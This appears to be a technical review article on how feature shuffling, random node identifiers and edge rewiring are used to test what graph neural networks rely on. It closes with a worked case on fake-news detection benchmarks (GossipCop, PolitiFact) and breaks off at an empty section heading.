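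How much a shuffle changes depends on how varied the features are. Suppose a molecule has eight carbon atoms and two oxygens, and the only feature is atom type. After a random shuffle within the molecule, each carbon position has an 80 per cent chance of receiving a carbon, and each oxygen position has a 20 per cent chance of receiving an oxygen. On average, 6.8 of the ten positions keep their atom type. A small drop in accuracy could then mean that the model hardly relies on where each atom type appears, or that the shuffle changed too few positions to reveal that it does.

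### Shuffling within a class can raise accuracy

Shuffling features can raise a model's accuracy, even though it seems only to remove information. *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports this for node classification. The researchers shuffled features among nodes of the same class, kept training and test nodes apart, and trained a new model on each shuffled graph. Twelve of their 24 datasets had high class homophily, meaning that edges mostly join nodes of the same class. On all twelve, the accuracy of GCNII, a GNN, rose as they shuffled more of the nodes. The average gain was four percentage points, and the largest was ten.

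Two simpler methods showed no change: an MLP, which receives only the features, and label propagation, which ignores features and passes known labels along the edges. The shuffle had evidently not made the features or the edges more informative on their own, so the gain had to come from the relation between them.

A GNN averages over neighbours, which helps partly because the neighbours' individual deviations from their class centre cancel out. Suppose that one class has features centred on +1 and the other on −1, and that a model averages the features of each node's neighbours and predicts the class from the sign. A node in the +1 class has four neighbours, all of the same class. If they deviate from the class centre by +0.5, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.4, the deviations cancel and the average is +1. But if unusual nodes tend to be connected to other unusual nodes, the deviations might be −1.4, −1.2,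 −1.6 and −1.0. The average is then −0.3, and the prediction is wrong. Shuffling features among nodes of the same class breaks up such clusters without changing any neighbour's class.

Lee and colleagues proved a version of this for large random graphs with two classes and a single feature. After one round of averaging, the error is lowest when the features within each class are unrelated to the edges, and it rises if connected nodes are unusually similar or unusually different. To measure this relation in real data, they subtracted the class average from each node's features, then compared the node's distance from its neighbours with its distance from other nodes. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and its absolute value averaged only 0.06 across the 24 datasets, so the gains came from breaking up a fairly weak relation.

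The effect depends on homophily. On the twelve datasets where edges often joined different classes, the average gain was half a point, and on one of them, Roman-Empire, accuracy fell steadily. Lee and colleagues suspect this is related to the graph's length, since its two most distant nodes are 6,824 edges apart.

Shuffling features within a class can add information because the shuffle uses the labels, including those of the test nodes. If two connected nodes of the same class have identical features because one was copied from the other, the second vector adds nothing to the first. After the shuffle, each node has a separate sample from that class, and the two together are better evidence of the class. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use this to improve real predictions, since it requires knowing the labels in advance. A shuffle that ignores the labels cannot add information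 about them, so accuracy can rise after one only if the model makes better use of the information that remains.

The same leak can occur in graph classification. For example, carbon might make up an average of 60 per cent of the atoms in toxic molecules and 50 per cent in harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each group. If the groups are equally large and the shares follow a normal distribution, a rule that calls a molecule toxic when its carbon share is above 55 per cent is right about 60 per cent of the time. Shuffling atoms within each class reduces the standard deviation to about five points for molecules of 100 atoms, and the same rule is then right about 84 per cent of the time. A high score after this kind of shuffle is therefore poor evidence about the original data.

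### Random vectors as node identifiers

In node classification there is often only one graph, so shuffling within the graph and shuffling across the dataset are the same operation. Features move between nodes while labels stay in place, which breaks the features' links to both label and position. Duong, Hoang and colleagues (2019) ran an early shuffling test in *On Node Features for Graph Neural Networks*. The score of a simplified GCN fell from 0.793 to 0.441 on Cora, a network of scientific papers joined by citations. It fell less on Reddit posts, from 0.947 to 0.770, and hardly changed on the knowledge graph NELL, from 0.810 to 0.798. Another method, Deep Graph Infomax, rose on NELL from 0.691 to 0.818. Duong and colleagues expected methods that rely more on features to lose more, and concluded that GraphSAGE lost the most. Its score fell below 0.1 on Reddit and NELL, but on Cora it lost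 less than the other two methods.

Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues report a more extreme case in *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (December 2025). The nodes of their graph are 13,752 computer products on Amazon, and edges join products that people often buy together. The task is to sort the products into ten categories, and each product's features record which of 767 words appear in its reviews. The researchers replaced every feature vector with a vector of Gaussian noise of the same length and retrained the models. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.833 to 0.079 for logistic regression, which ignores the edges. For a two-layer GCN, it rose from 0.853 to 0.859. When they hid 90 per cent of the training labels, the GCN still scored 0.815 on noise, against 0.835 on the real features.

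They attribute this to homophily. About 78 per cent of the edges join products in the same category, so the GCN can in effect take a vote among a product's neighbours. That explanation is incomplete, because a GCN averages the neighbours' features, not their labels, and an average of random vectors is another random vector. The vote works only if the model can infer a neighbour's category from its vector.

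Random vectors make this possible if the model treats them as names. Write $r_u$ for the vector of node *u*, with *d* = 767 random entries. The inner product of $r_u$ with itself is about 767, while its inner product with another node's vector is typically within about 28 of zero. The vectors are thus nearly perpendicular, although there are 18 times as many nodes as dimensions. Now give each category *c* the weights

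$$w_c=\frac1d\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{train},\;y_u=c}r_u \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w_c\cdot\sum_{u\in N(v)}r_u\;\approx\;\#\{\text{training neighbours of }v\text{ in category }c\}$$

Each neighbour from the training set adds about 1 to the score of its own category and a little random error to the others. For a test product with 36 neighbours, of which 78 per cent share its category and 80 per cent are in the training set, the correct category scores about 22. With 1,100 training products in a category, the random error has a standard deviation of about 7, so the correct category usually scores highest. A trained GCN may not learn these exact weights, but they show that a linear layer can use noise to estimate how many training neighbours belong to each category.

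Cui and colleagues' results support this account. On Cora, GraphSAGE with mean aggregation scored 17.9 per cent when every node had the same constant feature and 56.1 per cent with random vectors. Neither kind of feature contains information about the labels, and the edges were the same, so the difference must come from the model being able to tell nodes apart. Explicit identifiers, which give each node its own position in the vector, scored 58.2 per cent, about the same as random vectors. The real features scored 80.2 per cent. With only 20 labelled papers per class, many papers probably had few labelled neighbours, which may be why identifiers did so much worse on Cora than on the Amazon graph.

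The dimension of the random vectors should matter too, because single random numbers cannot be nearly perpendicular to each other. Liu and colleagues found that on a group of single-graph datasets, a GCN did much worse with one random number per node and about as badly with a constant, but recovered when they gave it node degrees. Their datasets differ from the Amazon graph in other ways, so dimension may not be the only reason the results differ.

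Shuffled features can also serve as identifiers, as long as most nodes have distinctive vectors. This may be why the simplified GCN kept so much of its score on Reddit and NELL.

The retraining test by Subedi and colleagues shows that edges, identifiers and training labels together are enough to predict the categories in this dataset. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that "structure alone" drives the GCN's predictions. The GCN they trained on real features may well have relied on those features, which a frozen-model test could check.

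### Why identifiers do not carry over to new graphs

The vote works only if the test nodes are in the same graph as the training nodes and the random vectors stay the same. A new graph has new vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to all the old ones, so the learned weights produce only random error. Graph classification also has no node labels to vote with. A model can memorise the noise in each training graph, but that doesn't help it classify any other graph.

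In Cui and colleagues' graph-classification results, a constant feature gave accuracy 13 or 14 points higher than random vectors, reversing the result on Cora, where random vectors were 38 points better. On IMDB-B, where guessing gives 50 per cent, GraphSAGE with sum aggregation reached 67.9 per cent with a constant feature and 54.0 with random vectors. On MUTAG the figures were 79.9 and 66.9.

*Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) describes another problem with fixed identifiers. Two copies of the same *N* identifiers cannot label one graph of 2*N* nodes, because every identifier would occur twice, whereas 2*N* independent random vectors can label either that graph or two graphs of *N* nodes. The numbering is also arbitrary, so node 7 in one molecule has no particular relation to node 7 in another.

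Random identifiers can help on new graphs if the model only checks whether two of them match. For example, a GNN can pass identifiers along the edges for two rounds and detect a triangle from a match in the third. Its answer is then the same whichever random values the nodes receive. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, proved that a GNN can do this, but found that GNNs tend not to learn it. They trained three architectures on three molecular datasets and a citation network, giving the nodes new random identifiers in every round of training. They then drew 10,000 sets of identifiers for each example and recorded how often the most common prediction came up. This share was high at first and in most cases fell as training went on. In some experiments it approached 0.5, the lowest possible value with two labels,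 which means the prediction depended almost entirely on the random numbers.

They also proved that a model can give consistent answers on every training graph but inconsistent ones on test graphs. Anyone who replaces features with noise in a graph-classification test should therefore draw the noise several times. Otherwise, a low score may come from the model overfitting to its identifiers, even though the structure contained useful information.

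### Four controls side by side

Each operation removes something different, so it helps to run several on the same data. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (Azizpour, Navarro and Segarra, 2025) compares a GNN on intact data with four controls for node classification: an MLP on the features alone, a GNN on shuffled features, a GNN on Gaussian noise, and a GNN with the real features on a random graph with the same number of edges. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the paper's eight datasets.

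| Dataset | Intact GNN | MLP, no edges | Shuffled features | Gaussian noise | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 85.8 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 37.0 |
| PubMed (papers) | 88.9 | 88.7 | 47.4 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| Computers (products) | 90.6 | 81.6 | 51.1 | 85.5 | 37.6 |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 82.8 | 83.6 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 78.4 |

The MLP does about as well as the GNN on both PubMed and Wisconsin, even though the edges are informative on PubMed. With noise in place of the real features, a GNN still reaches 76 per cent on PubMed, so the edges contain much of the same information as the words. On Wisconsin it drops to 47 per cent, so the GNN relies almost entirely on the features there.

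A GNN's score with random edges understates how useful the features are, so an MLP is needed for comparison. On Cora, a GNN with real features and random edges scores only 37 per cent, while an MLP scores 74 per cent with the same features. Most of the drop comes from the GNN averaging each paper's words with those of unrelated papers.

GNNs did better with noise than with shuffled features on all eight datasets, although on Wisconsin the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Azizpour and colleagues had expected this because, in their theory, a GCN's error can grow when nodes of the same class have very different features, as they do after a shuffle. A second likely reason is that reviews of different products share many words, so real feature vectors overlap and identify nodes less well than Gaussian ones. On Computers, testing only shuffled features would have underestimated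 how well a GNN can do without meaningful features, giving 51 per cent when 85 was possible.

Azizpour and colleagues found that noise lowered their GIN's accuracy on Amazon Computers by five points. Subedi and colleagues used the same dataset, but noise did not lower the F1 score of their GCN. How fully noise can replace the features therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

These controls prepared for a finer test, which computes the permutation importance of each column of $X$ and drops the least important features. Setting a column to zero instead of permuting it changed which features the test kept. A GNN retrained on only the top 2 per cent of Cora's word features reached 79.2 per cent accuracy with the permutation ranking and 76.1 per cent with the zeroing ranking.

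Giving every node the same constant feature would be a useful fifth control, because it would show how much a GNN can do with the edges when it has no node identifiers. Graph classification would also need two shuffled-features controls, one that shuffles features within each graph and one that shuffles them across the dataset.

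## Edge perturbation and what each version leaves intact

Edge perturbation, like feature shuffling, covers several operations that test different things. If a toxicity model only counts a molecule's bonds, deleting bonds would change its output, but moving them around would not.

### Operations on the adjacency matrix

The two most drastic versions delete every edge, which sets $A$ to zero, or join every pair of nodes, which sets every entry off the diagonal to 1. Coupette and colleagues call the results the empty graph and the complete graph. In both, the edges depend only on the number of nodes, so the only information left is the set of feature vectors. Liu and colleagues point out that a GNN processes the nodes separately in the first case and together in the second. In the earlier five-node graph, with features 1, 1, 2, 3 and 0, one round of adding returns each node's own feature if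 there are no edges, and 7, the sum of all five, at every node if every pair is joined. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours', could use the complete graph to compare each node with the rest. The two tests can therefore give different accuracies.

A less drastic version replaces the *m* edges of a graph with *n* nodes by *m* edges drawn at random from the $n(n-1)/2$ possible node pairs. This keeps the average degree, $2m/n$, which can be a strong signal. On IMDB-B, the small MLP that received only the average degree was almost as accurate as a GIN that received every edge.

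The degrees of individual nodes do change. Many real networks have a few nodes with very many edges, but a random graph of this kind has hardly any such nodes. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, consider such graphs too simple a standard of comparison, because a network's degrees constrain many of its other properties. They prefer random graphs in which every node keeps its degree, which degree-preserving rewiring can produce.

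Liu and colleagues also cut graphs into fragments, in two ways. The first removes long-range connections by picking a random node, separating all nodes within *k* steps of it from the rest of the graph, and repeating this on what is left. The second is meant to cut between dense regions. It uses the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L=D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. This vector tends to have the same sign throughout a dense region. For two triangles joined by one edge, its entries are proportional to 1, 1 and 0.56 on one triangle and −0.56, −1 and −1 on the other, so separating positive from negative nodes cuts only the joining edge. The procedure stops once the largest piece has fewer than 20 nodes, so a small molecule may not be cut at all.

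Another version permutes the adjacency matrix, as Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) did in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts*. If the same permutation *P* reorders the rows and columns, the graph keeps its shape but its parts move to different nodes. A graph classifier gives the same answer however the nodes are numbered, so

$$f(PAP^{\top},X)=f(A,P^{\top}X)$$

In graph classification, this permutation is the same test as shuffling features within each graph. In node classification, the labels stay with the features, so the permutation breaks the link between the edges and both the features and the labels.

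Finally, one can give each example the edges of another. The two graphs need the same number of nodes, unless the other example's nodes are moved along with its edges. Moving the nodes changes the features too, so a drop in accuracy no longer shows that the model relied on the edges.

| Operation | Number of nodes | Number of edges | Degree of each node | Triangles | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
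| Delete all edges | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Join every pair | kept | lost | lost | lost, since every three nodes form one | always connected |
| Random graph, same number of edges | kept | kept | only the average kept | not kept | not guaranteed |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | kept | kept | kept | not kept | not guaranteed |
| Cut into random fragments | kept | reduced | kept away from the cuts | kept inside fragments | lost |
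| Cut along the Fiedler vector | kept | reduced | kept away from the cuts | mostly kept | lost |
| Permute the adjacency matrix | kept | kept | same degrees, different nodes | same number, different nodes | kept |
| Exchange between examples | only if the two match | only if the two match | replaced | replaced | replaced |

Comparing two rows can narrow down what a model uses. If accuracy holds under degree-preserving rewiring but drops when the graph is replaced by a random one with the same number of edges, the model probably depends on degrees. Isolating the effect of triangles is much harder. Fosdick and colleagues report that rewiring while holding the number of triangles fixed cannot reach every graph with that many triangles, even when three or four edges move at once.

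### The double-edge swap

The usual method of degree-preserving rewiring is the double-edge swap, which the mathematician Julius Petersen suggested in 1891. Fosdick and colleagues give it as an algorithm for graphs without self-loops (edges from a node to itself) or duplicate edges:

1. Pick two edges at random, *u*–*v* and *x*–*y*.
2. Pick one of the two ways to exchange their ends at random, either *u*–*x* and *v*–*y* or *u*–*y* and *v*–*x*.
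3. If this would create a self-loop or a duplicate edge, keep the graph as it is. Otherwise, replace the old edges with the new ones.
4. Count this as one step in either case, and go back to step 1.

Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so all degrees stay the same. Take six nodes that form two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. Every node has degree 2. Four steps might go as follows:

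| Step | Edges picked | Proposed edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 and 4–5 | 1–4 and 2–5 | accepted: the graph is now a ring, 1–4–6–5–2–3–1 |
| 2 | 1–4 and 4–6 | 1–6 and 4–4 | self-loop, so the graph stays the same |
| 3 | 1–4 and 5–6 | 1–5 and 4–6 | 4–6 already exists, so the graph stays the same |
| 4 | 1–4 and 5–6 | 1–6 and 4–5 | accepted: a different ring, 1–6–4–5–2–3–1 |

The first swap destroyed both triangles and connected the graph, without changing a single degree.

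There are 70 ways to join six numbered nodes so that each has degree 2, of which 60 are rings and 10 are pairs of triangles. Fosdick and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually produces every possible graph equally often, so it should give a ring 85.7 per cent of the time. A pair of triangles becomes a ring in 18 of its 30 possible swaps, and a ring becomes a pair of triangles in 3 of its 30. Starting from two triangles, the chance of having a ring is 60 per cent after one step, 78 per cent after two and 85.5 per cent after five.

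Steps that leave the graph unchanged still have to count. If a program instead kept picking edges until the graph changed, it would visit pairs of triangles 20 per cent of the time instead of 14.3, because two triangles allow 18 changes and a ring only 12. According to Fosdick and colleagues, this is the typical mistake in incorrect versions of the algorithm.

How many steps a large graph needs is less clear. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, describe the method as an asymptotic solution, which is exact only as the number of steps goes to infinity. The theoretical bounds that Fosdick and colleagues cite are far too large to be useful, but experiments suggest that a reasonable number of swaps is usually enough. Liu and colleagues, who do not aim for a fully random graph, stop after rewiring half of the edges.

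Rewired molecules also look more like real ones than random graphs do. If the graph of butane includes hydrogens, rewiring preserves each carbon's four bonds and each hydrogen's single bond. It can turn butane, a chain of four carbons, into isobutane, which has the same atoms but is branched. It can also produce a ring of four carbons and a separate pair of hydrogens. A random graph with the same number of edges could give a hydrogen four bonds.

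### A star cannot be rewired

A star consists of a hub joined to every other node, with no other edges. Any two of its edges share the hub, so call them *h*–*a* and *h*–*b*. One possible swap gives *h*–*h* and *a*–*b*, which includes a self-loop. The other gives *h*–*b* and *a*–*h*, the same two edges as before. The algorithm therefore never changes the graph, however long it runs.

No method of degree-preserving rewiring can change a star without creating a self-loop. In a star with *n* nodes, the hub has *n* − 1 edges and each of the *n* − 1 other nodes has one, so without self-loops the hub must be joined to every other node, which leaves no edges to place elsewhere. Fosdick and colleagues show the smallest case, with degrees 2, 1 and 1, where the only alternative to the star has a self-loop.

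More generally, a graph cannot be rewired if it has no two edges *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* for which *a*–*d* and *b*–*c* are both missing. *Adjacency relationships forced by a degree sequence* (2015) attributes this result to Fulkerson, Hoffman and McAndrew. Such graphs are called threshold graphs. *On degree sequences of undirected, directed, and bidirected graphs* (2015) explains that one can build any of them by adding nodes one at a time, each joined either to all the existing nodes or to none. In a star, only the last node added, the hub, is joined to the others. Complete graphs are threshold graphs too.

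A degree-preserving test therefore leaves a dataset of stars unchanged. Even a model that depended entirely on the edges would make the same predictions before and after, so stable accuracy would not show that a model ignores them. Retraining would not help, because the training data would be the same. This matters for fake news detection, where some datasets consist largely of stars or near-stars.

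If only some of the test graphs are stars, which rewiring cannot change, the drop in overall accuracy understates the effect of rewiring on the others. Suppose 60 per cent of the test graphs are stars and a model scores 90 per cent on every kind of graph. If rewiring lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent on the graphs that can change, its overall accuracy falls only to 74 per cent.

Swaps can rewire other graphs without changing their shape. If a star has one extra node attached to an outer node, swaps can change which nodes occupy those positions, but the graph always keeps this structure. The five-node graph with the triangle has only one alternative, in which nodes 1 and 5 exchange positions and the triangle remains.

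It therefore helps to report how many edges moved in each graph before looking at accuracy. A star graph is determined entirely by its number of nodes and which node is the hub. Randomly permuting the adjacency matrix can test whether a model uses the hub's identity, because it moves the hub to a different node with probability $(n-1)/n$.

### What stable accuracy can mean

Even when rewiring does change the graphs, there are several reasons why accuracy might stay the same.

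A model can rely on the edges even when they contain no information about the label. In the earlier experiment where coin flips determined the edges, the GNN relied on them and lost three points of accuracy as a result. Rewiring such a graph completely at random gives another graph that coin flips could equally well have produced, so the model's expected accuracy would stay the same even though its predictions depend on the edges. Counting how many individual predictions change would reveal that dependence.

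A model may also be unaffected by edge perturbation because it gets the same information from another input. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied G-Retriever, a system that answers questions about graphs. Its language model receives a written description of the graph's nodes and edges, and a vector that a GNN computes from the same graph. In a frozen-model test, they replaced the vector with one computed from another question's graph. The score fell by only 0.55 to 1.10 points on three benchmarks, too little to separate from noise by their criteria. Randomly rewiring the edges before computing the vector made no clear difference either. Removing the written description lowered the score by 19 to 51 points, so the model needed information about the graph but got it from the text.

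Coupette and colleagues allow for this in their retraining tests. They retune models on perturbed graphs, train them from several starting points and compare the whole distributions of scores. If the distributions do not differ significantly, they conclude only that the edges add no information for the task beyond what the rest of the data provides.

A third possibility is that the edges contain information the model cannot extract. Suppose one class consists of pairs of triangles, the other of rings of six nodes, and every node has the feature 1. Each node has two neighbours in both classes. If each node repeatedly adds its neighbours' values to its own, every node has the value 3 after one round and 9 after two, so no number of rounds will distinguish the classes. If a weaker cue in the features allowed the model to reach 70 per cent accuracy, rewiring would leave it at 70, although the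 edges alone could give 100. Liu and colleagues chose their models partly for this reason, since testing a model that is not expressive enough cannot show that a property matters.

In other cases a model could use the information but doesn't. Di Francesco and colleagues retrained G-Retriever's GNN so that its vectors differed more from graph to graph. On one benchmark of short arguments, they could recover information about the graph much better from the new vectors, but replacing the graph had no clear effect on the answers, even after they removed the written description of the graph.

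Finally, rewiring may preserve the property the model uses. In the five-node example, the total after one round of adding depends on the edges only through the node degrees, so it stays at 24 under any degree-preserving rewiring but drops to 7 if all the edges are deleted. Degree-preserving rewiring therefore can't show that a model computing this total uses the edges.

Partial rewiring can leave even more intact. Suppose that ten categories are equally common and that 78 per cent of a product's edges lead to its own category, about the same share as in the Amazon graph. If half the edges move to random products, about 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 10 = 44 per cent still lead to the right category. Each of the other nine categories gets about 6 per cent, so a vote among the neighbours will usually still be correct.

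Further tests can distinguish between most of these cases. If deleting all the edges lowers accuracy but rewiring them does not, the model may depend on node degrees, though the drop could also occur because a graph without edges is unfamiliar input. Retraining without edges shows whether the features can make up for their absence. If a more expressive model did better with the original edges than with rewired ones, that would show there was useful information in the edges that the first model did not use.

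### Neighbours taken from other examples

*LLM as Graph Kernel* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used edge perturbations to test RAMP, in which a language model takes over message passing. For each node, the model reads the node's full text and compressed summaries of its neighbours' texts. One task is node classification on Citeseer, a network of 3,327 scientific papers in six categories, with citations as edges. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with four kinds of neighbours.

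| Neighbours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 74.83 |
| Exchanged between papers in the same part of the network | 74.41 |
| None (the same base language model, fine-tuned on text alone) | 74.35 |
| Taken from other examples | 73.11 |

Zhang and colleagues call these results "definitive". They conclude that RAMP reasons over the structure it receives and that its gains depend on meaningful connections between papers.

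The differences are very small. The test set is a fifth of the data, or about 665 papers. Using correct neighbours instead of none raised the number of papers classified correctly by about three. Using neighbours from other examples lowered it by about eight compared with no neighbours, and by about eleven compared with correct ones.

McNemar's test is a standard way to judge such differences. It considers only the papers that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and tests whether they are split more unevenly than coin flips would plausibly produce. A lead of three papers can never be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because even if those three were the only disagreements, all of them would go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. A lead of eight is significant only if there are at most 12 disagreements, and a lead of eleven only if there are at most 25. The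 published accuracies do not show how many there were. The lead of eight comes from comparing two separately fine-tuned models, which could easily disagree on more than 12 of the 665 papers. The lead of eleven is more likely to be significant, since it comes from comparing one model with itself.

Zhang and colleagues report the last figure as 73.11 ± 0.06, where the 0.06 covers only the variation between three random shuffles. They trained with one fixed random seed, so the 0.06 does not include variation between training runs or variation due to which papers ended up in the test set.

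Di Francesco and colleagues used a stricter standard for G-Retriever. When they ran the same model twice on the same 1,628 questions, its score changed by 1.04 points because tiny rounding differences altered many of its answers. In another check, they swapped input vectors that were identical to within 0.0003, and the score fell by 1.72 points. McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 0.015 for that drop, although the swap removed no information about the graph. They therefore required a difference of more than two points as well as a *p*-value below 0.05.

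By coincidence, 1.72 points is also the largest difference in the Citeseer table. RAMP may be less noisy than G-Retriever, since Zhang and colleagues say its results repeat exactly on identical hardware. Even so, "definitive" is too strong for a single training run and a difference of eleven papers.

Giving a paper the neighbours from another example changes the neighbours' texts as well as the edges. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that RAMP uses the pattern of citations, or only that irrelevant text interferes with its predictions.

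Wrong neighbours can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the correct ones barely help. Finkelshtein and colleagues tested the language model o4-mini on a version of Citeseer, with prompts that included the texts and known labels of papers up to two citations away. Permuting the adjacency matrix reduced its accuracy from 69.4 to 45.1 per cent, a far larger drop than RAMP's. But it scored 68.2 with no neighbours, so the correct ones had added only 1.2 points. The correct neighbours helped much more on Cora, where the model scored 83.4 with them and 64.2 with no neighbours. Permutation reduced its score there to 44.5, so it depended heavily on the neighbours it was given in both datasets.

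RAMP's own results on other datasets are better evidence that neighbours help. It beat the text-only model by 2.9 points on PubMed, which has about 3,900 test papers, and by 2.4 points on Arxiv, which has 10,000. Gaps that large on so many papers are unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the gain could come from RAMP's extra pre-training on other scientific texts, which the text-only model did not have.

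It is also unclear how much the exact citations matter. On Cora, RAMP scored 84.87 per cent with the correct neighbours and 84.32 with neighbours exchanged between papers in the same part of the network. The text-only model scored 82.65, so about three quarters of the gain remained after the exchange. Nearby papers in a citation network often share a topic, so the exchanged neighbours were probably still informative. Repeating the exchange between examples on PubMed, with several training runs, would be a much stronger test than the one on Citeseer.

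## A worked case: fake-news detection from sharing patterns

Many researchers have trained GNNs to detect fake news from the way a story spreads. *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019) concluded that the social network and the pattern of sharing were important for accuracy. In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) applied feature shuffling and edge perturbation to two popular benchmarks, GossipCop and PolitiFact, and concluded that structure plays a negligible role in them. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but two GNNs still classified about 80 per cent of GossipCop stories correctly with features shuffled across the whole dataset, which is hard to explain if structure hardly matters.

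### From news story to graph

GossipCop contains 5,464 graphs about celebrity news, and PolitiFact contains 314 about political claims. Half the stories in each are fake. Each graph's root node is a news article, and the other nodes are Twitter users who shared it. Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021) built the graphs from an older repository, FakeNewsNet, in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*. Both collections are still used, for instance in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026).

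A user's features describe what that person usually tweets about. Dou and colleagues collected up to 200 recent tweets from each user, converted each tweet to a vector of 768 numbers with the language model BERT, and averaged the vectors. The root's features come from the article's text.

Many users appear in several graphs. When *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) merged all the GossipCop graphs into one network and treated the articles as a single node, 75,915 nodes remained. The separate graphs contain 308,798 user nodes, so the average user appears about four times. A random split therefore puts many of the same people in both the training and test data. A model could learn to recognise those who often share false stories, which would be of little use for a story shared by new users.

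The edges are partly guesses, because Twitter's data record who retweeted a story but not whose retweet they had seen. If a user followed someone who had already shared the story, Dou and colleagues drew an edge to the most recent such account. Otherwise they chose the account with the most followers. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt about 28,000 Twitter cascades (records of how one post spread) under different assumptions of this kind. For cascades of more than about 100 nodes, two versions of the same cascade typically had less than a fifth of their combined edges in common. Stable accuracy after rewiring therefore does not show that the real sharing paths are uninformative, because the original edges may not have recorded them well.

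### Accuracy on the intact graphs

Karn and Jensen compared five GNNs with an MLP that averages the feature vectors of all nodes and ignores the edges. Three of the GNNs are GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. The fourth, GCNFN, has two attention layers and combines their output with separately computed text features. The fifth, GNNCL, comes from *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection* (Han, Karunasekeran and Leckie, 2020). It uses DiffPool, a pooling method designed to group nodes into learned clusters and sum the vectors in each (Ying, Morris and colleagues, 2018, *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*).

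The accuracies come from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the graphs into ten parts, trains on nine, measures accuracy on the tenth and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The paper's results table and its text give different accuracies for several models. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a dash means the text gives no figure.

| Model | GossipCop, results table | GossipCop, text | PolitiFact, results table | PolitiFact, text |
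|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNFN | 96.1 ± 1.6 | 96.06 | 82.7 ± 5.5 | 82.71 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7 ± 1.8 | 95.54 | 76.3 ± 8.6 | – |
| GAT | 91.5 ± 3.9 | 95.26 | 82.1 ± 4.3 | – |
| GCN | 91.2 ± 1.7 | – | 70.5 ± 10.7 | – |
| GNNCL | 91.2 ± 6.3 | – | 80.7 ± 7.8 | – |
| MLP | 90.8 ± 3.0 | 93.87 | 74.3 ± 7.4 | 80.93 |

Karn and Jensen write that the MLP comes within one or two points of the GNNs. The results table shows this for four GNNs on GossipCop, but GCNFN leads the MLP by 5.3 points there, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. On PolitiFact, GCNFN's lead is 8.4 points in the table but 1.8 in the text. Each PolitiFact fold contains only about 31 graphs, so a single story can change a fold's score by about three percentage points, and few of the differences on that dataset are meaningful.

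GCNFN's lead may not come from the edges. If its extra text features describe the article, it receives the article's content separately, whereas the MLP averages the article with all the users. In a GossipCop graph of average size, which has 58 nodes, the article makes up less than 2 per cent of the MLP's averaged input. An MLP with the article's vector as a second input would be a fairer comparison.

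Dou and colleagues had already trained GCNFN on graphs with every edge deleted. Its accuracy fell from 95.47 to 93.92 per cent on GossipCop and from 85.61 to 81.63 per cent on PolitiFact. Both drops were statistically significant, so the edges did help. But this test left out the separate article features, and edges can make up for that by spreading the article's own vector to the users. Suppose each node in a 58-node star, with the article at the hub, takes the mean of its own vector and its neighbours'. Each of the 57 users' vectors is then half article, and the article's share of the pooled average rises from 2 to 49 per cent. The model may have needed the edges only to give the article more weight, which any star would do equally well.

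*Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison, but it uses a graph that links articles with similar wording, so its results have no bearing on sharing patterns. It reports an F1 score of 79.1 per cent for a GNN on FakeNewsNet, against 66.4 for an MLP, which seems to favour GNNs much more strongly than the earlier comparison does. The MLP's score also had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, against 1.7 for the GNN, which suggests that some of the MLP's runs failed.

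### Rewired edges

When Karn and Jensen rewired the edges at random and left the features in place, accuracy generally stayed above 90 per cent on GossipCop, and most models finished well above 70 per cent on PolitiFact. The paper plots a training curve for each model in each condition, and accuracy also rises during training on the perturbed graphs, so the models were retrained for this test. Karn and Jensen say that structure "is not essential to the decision process". If they mean this to cover GNNs trained on intact graphs, they would need to test those models on perturbed graphs without retraining them.

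The paper also does not state whether the rewiring preserved node degrees. Drawing 57 random edges among 58 nodes would destroy the hub and leave about eight nodes with no edges. Degree-preserving rewiring would preserve the hub's degree and leave pure stars unchanged, so stable accuracy would be much less informative. Neither method changes the number of nodes, so neither can test whether a model uses graph size.

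Han and colleagues instead added edges to graphs built from the same repository, linking users wherever one followed another. They trained GNNs on user-profile features with and without the extra edges. With them, accuracy fell from 81.1 to 80.5 per cent on PolitiFact and from 84.4 to 84.1 per cent on GossipCop. This supports the view that the exact edges matter little, although the number of nodes stayed the same here too.

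### The accuracy that survived the shuffle

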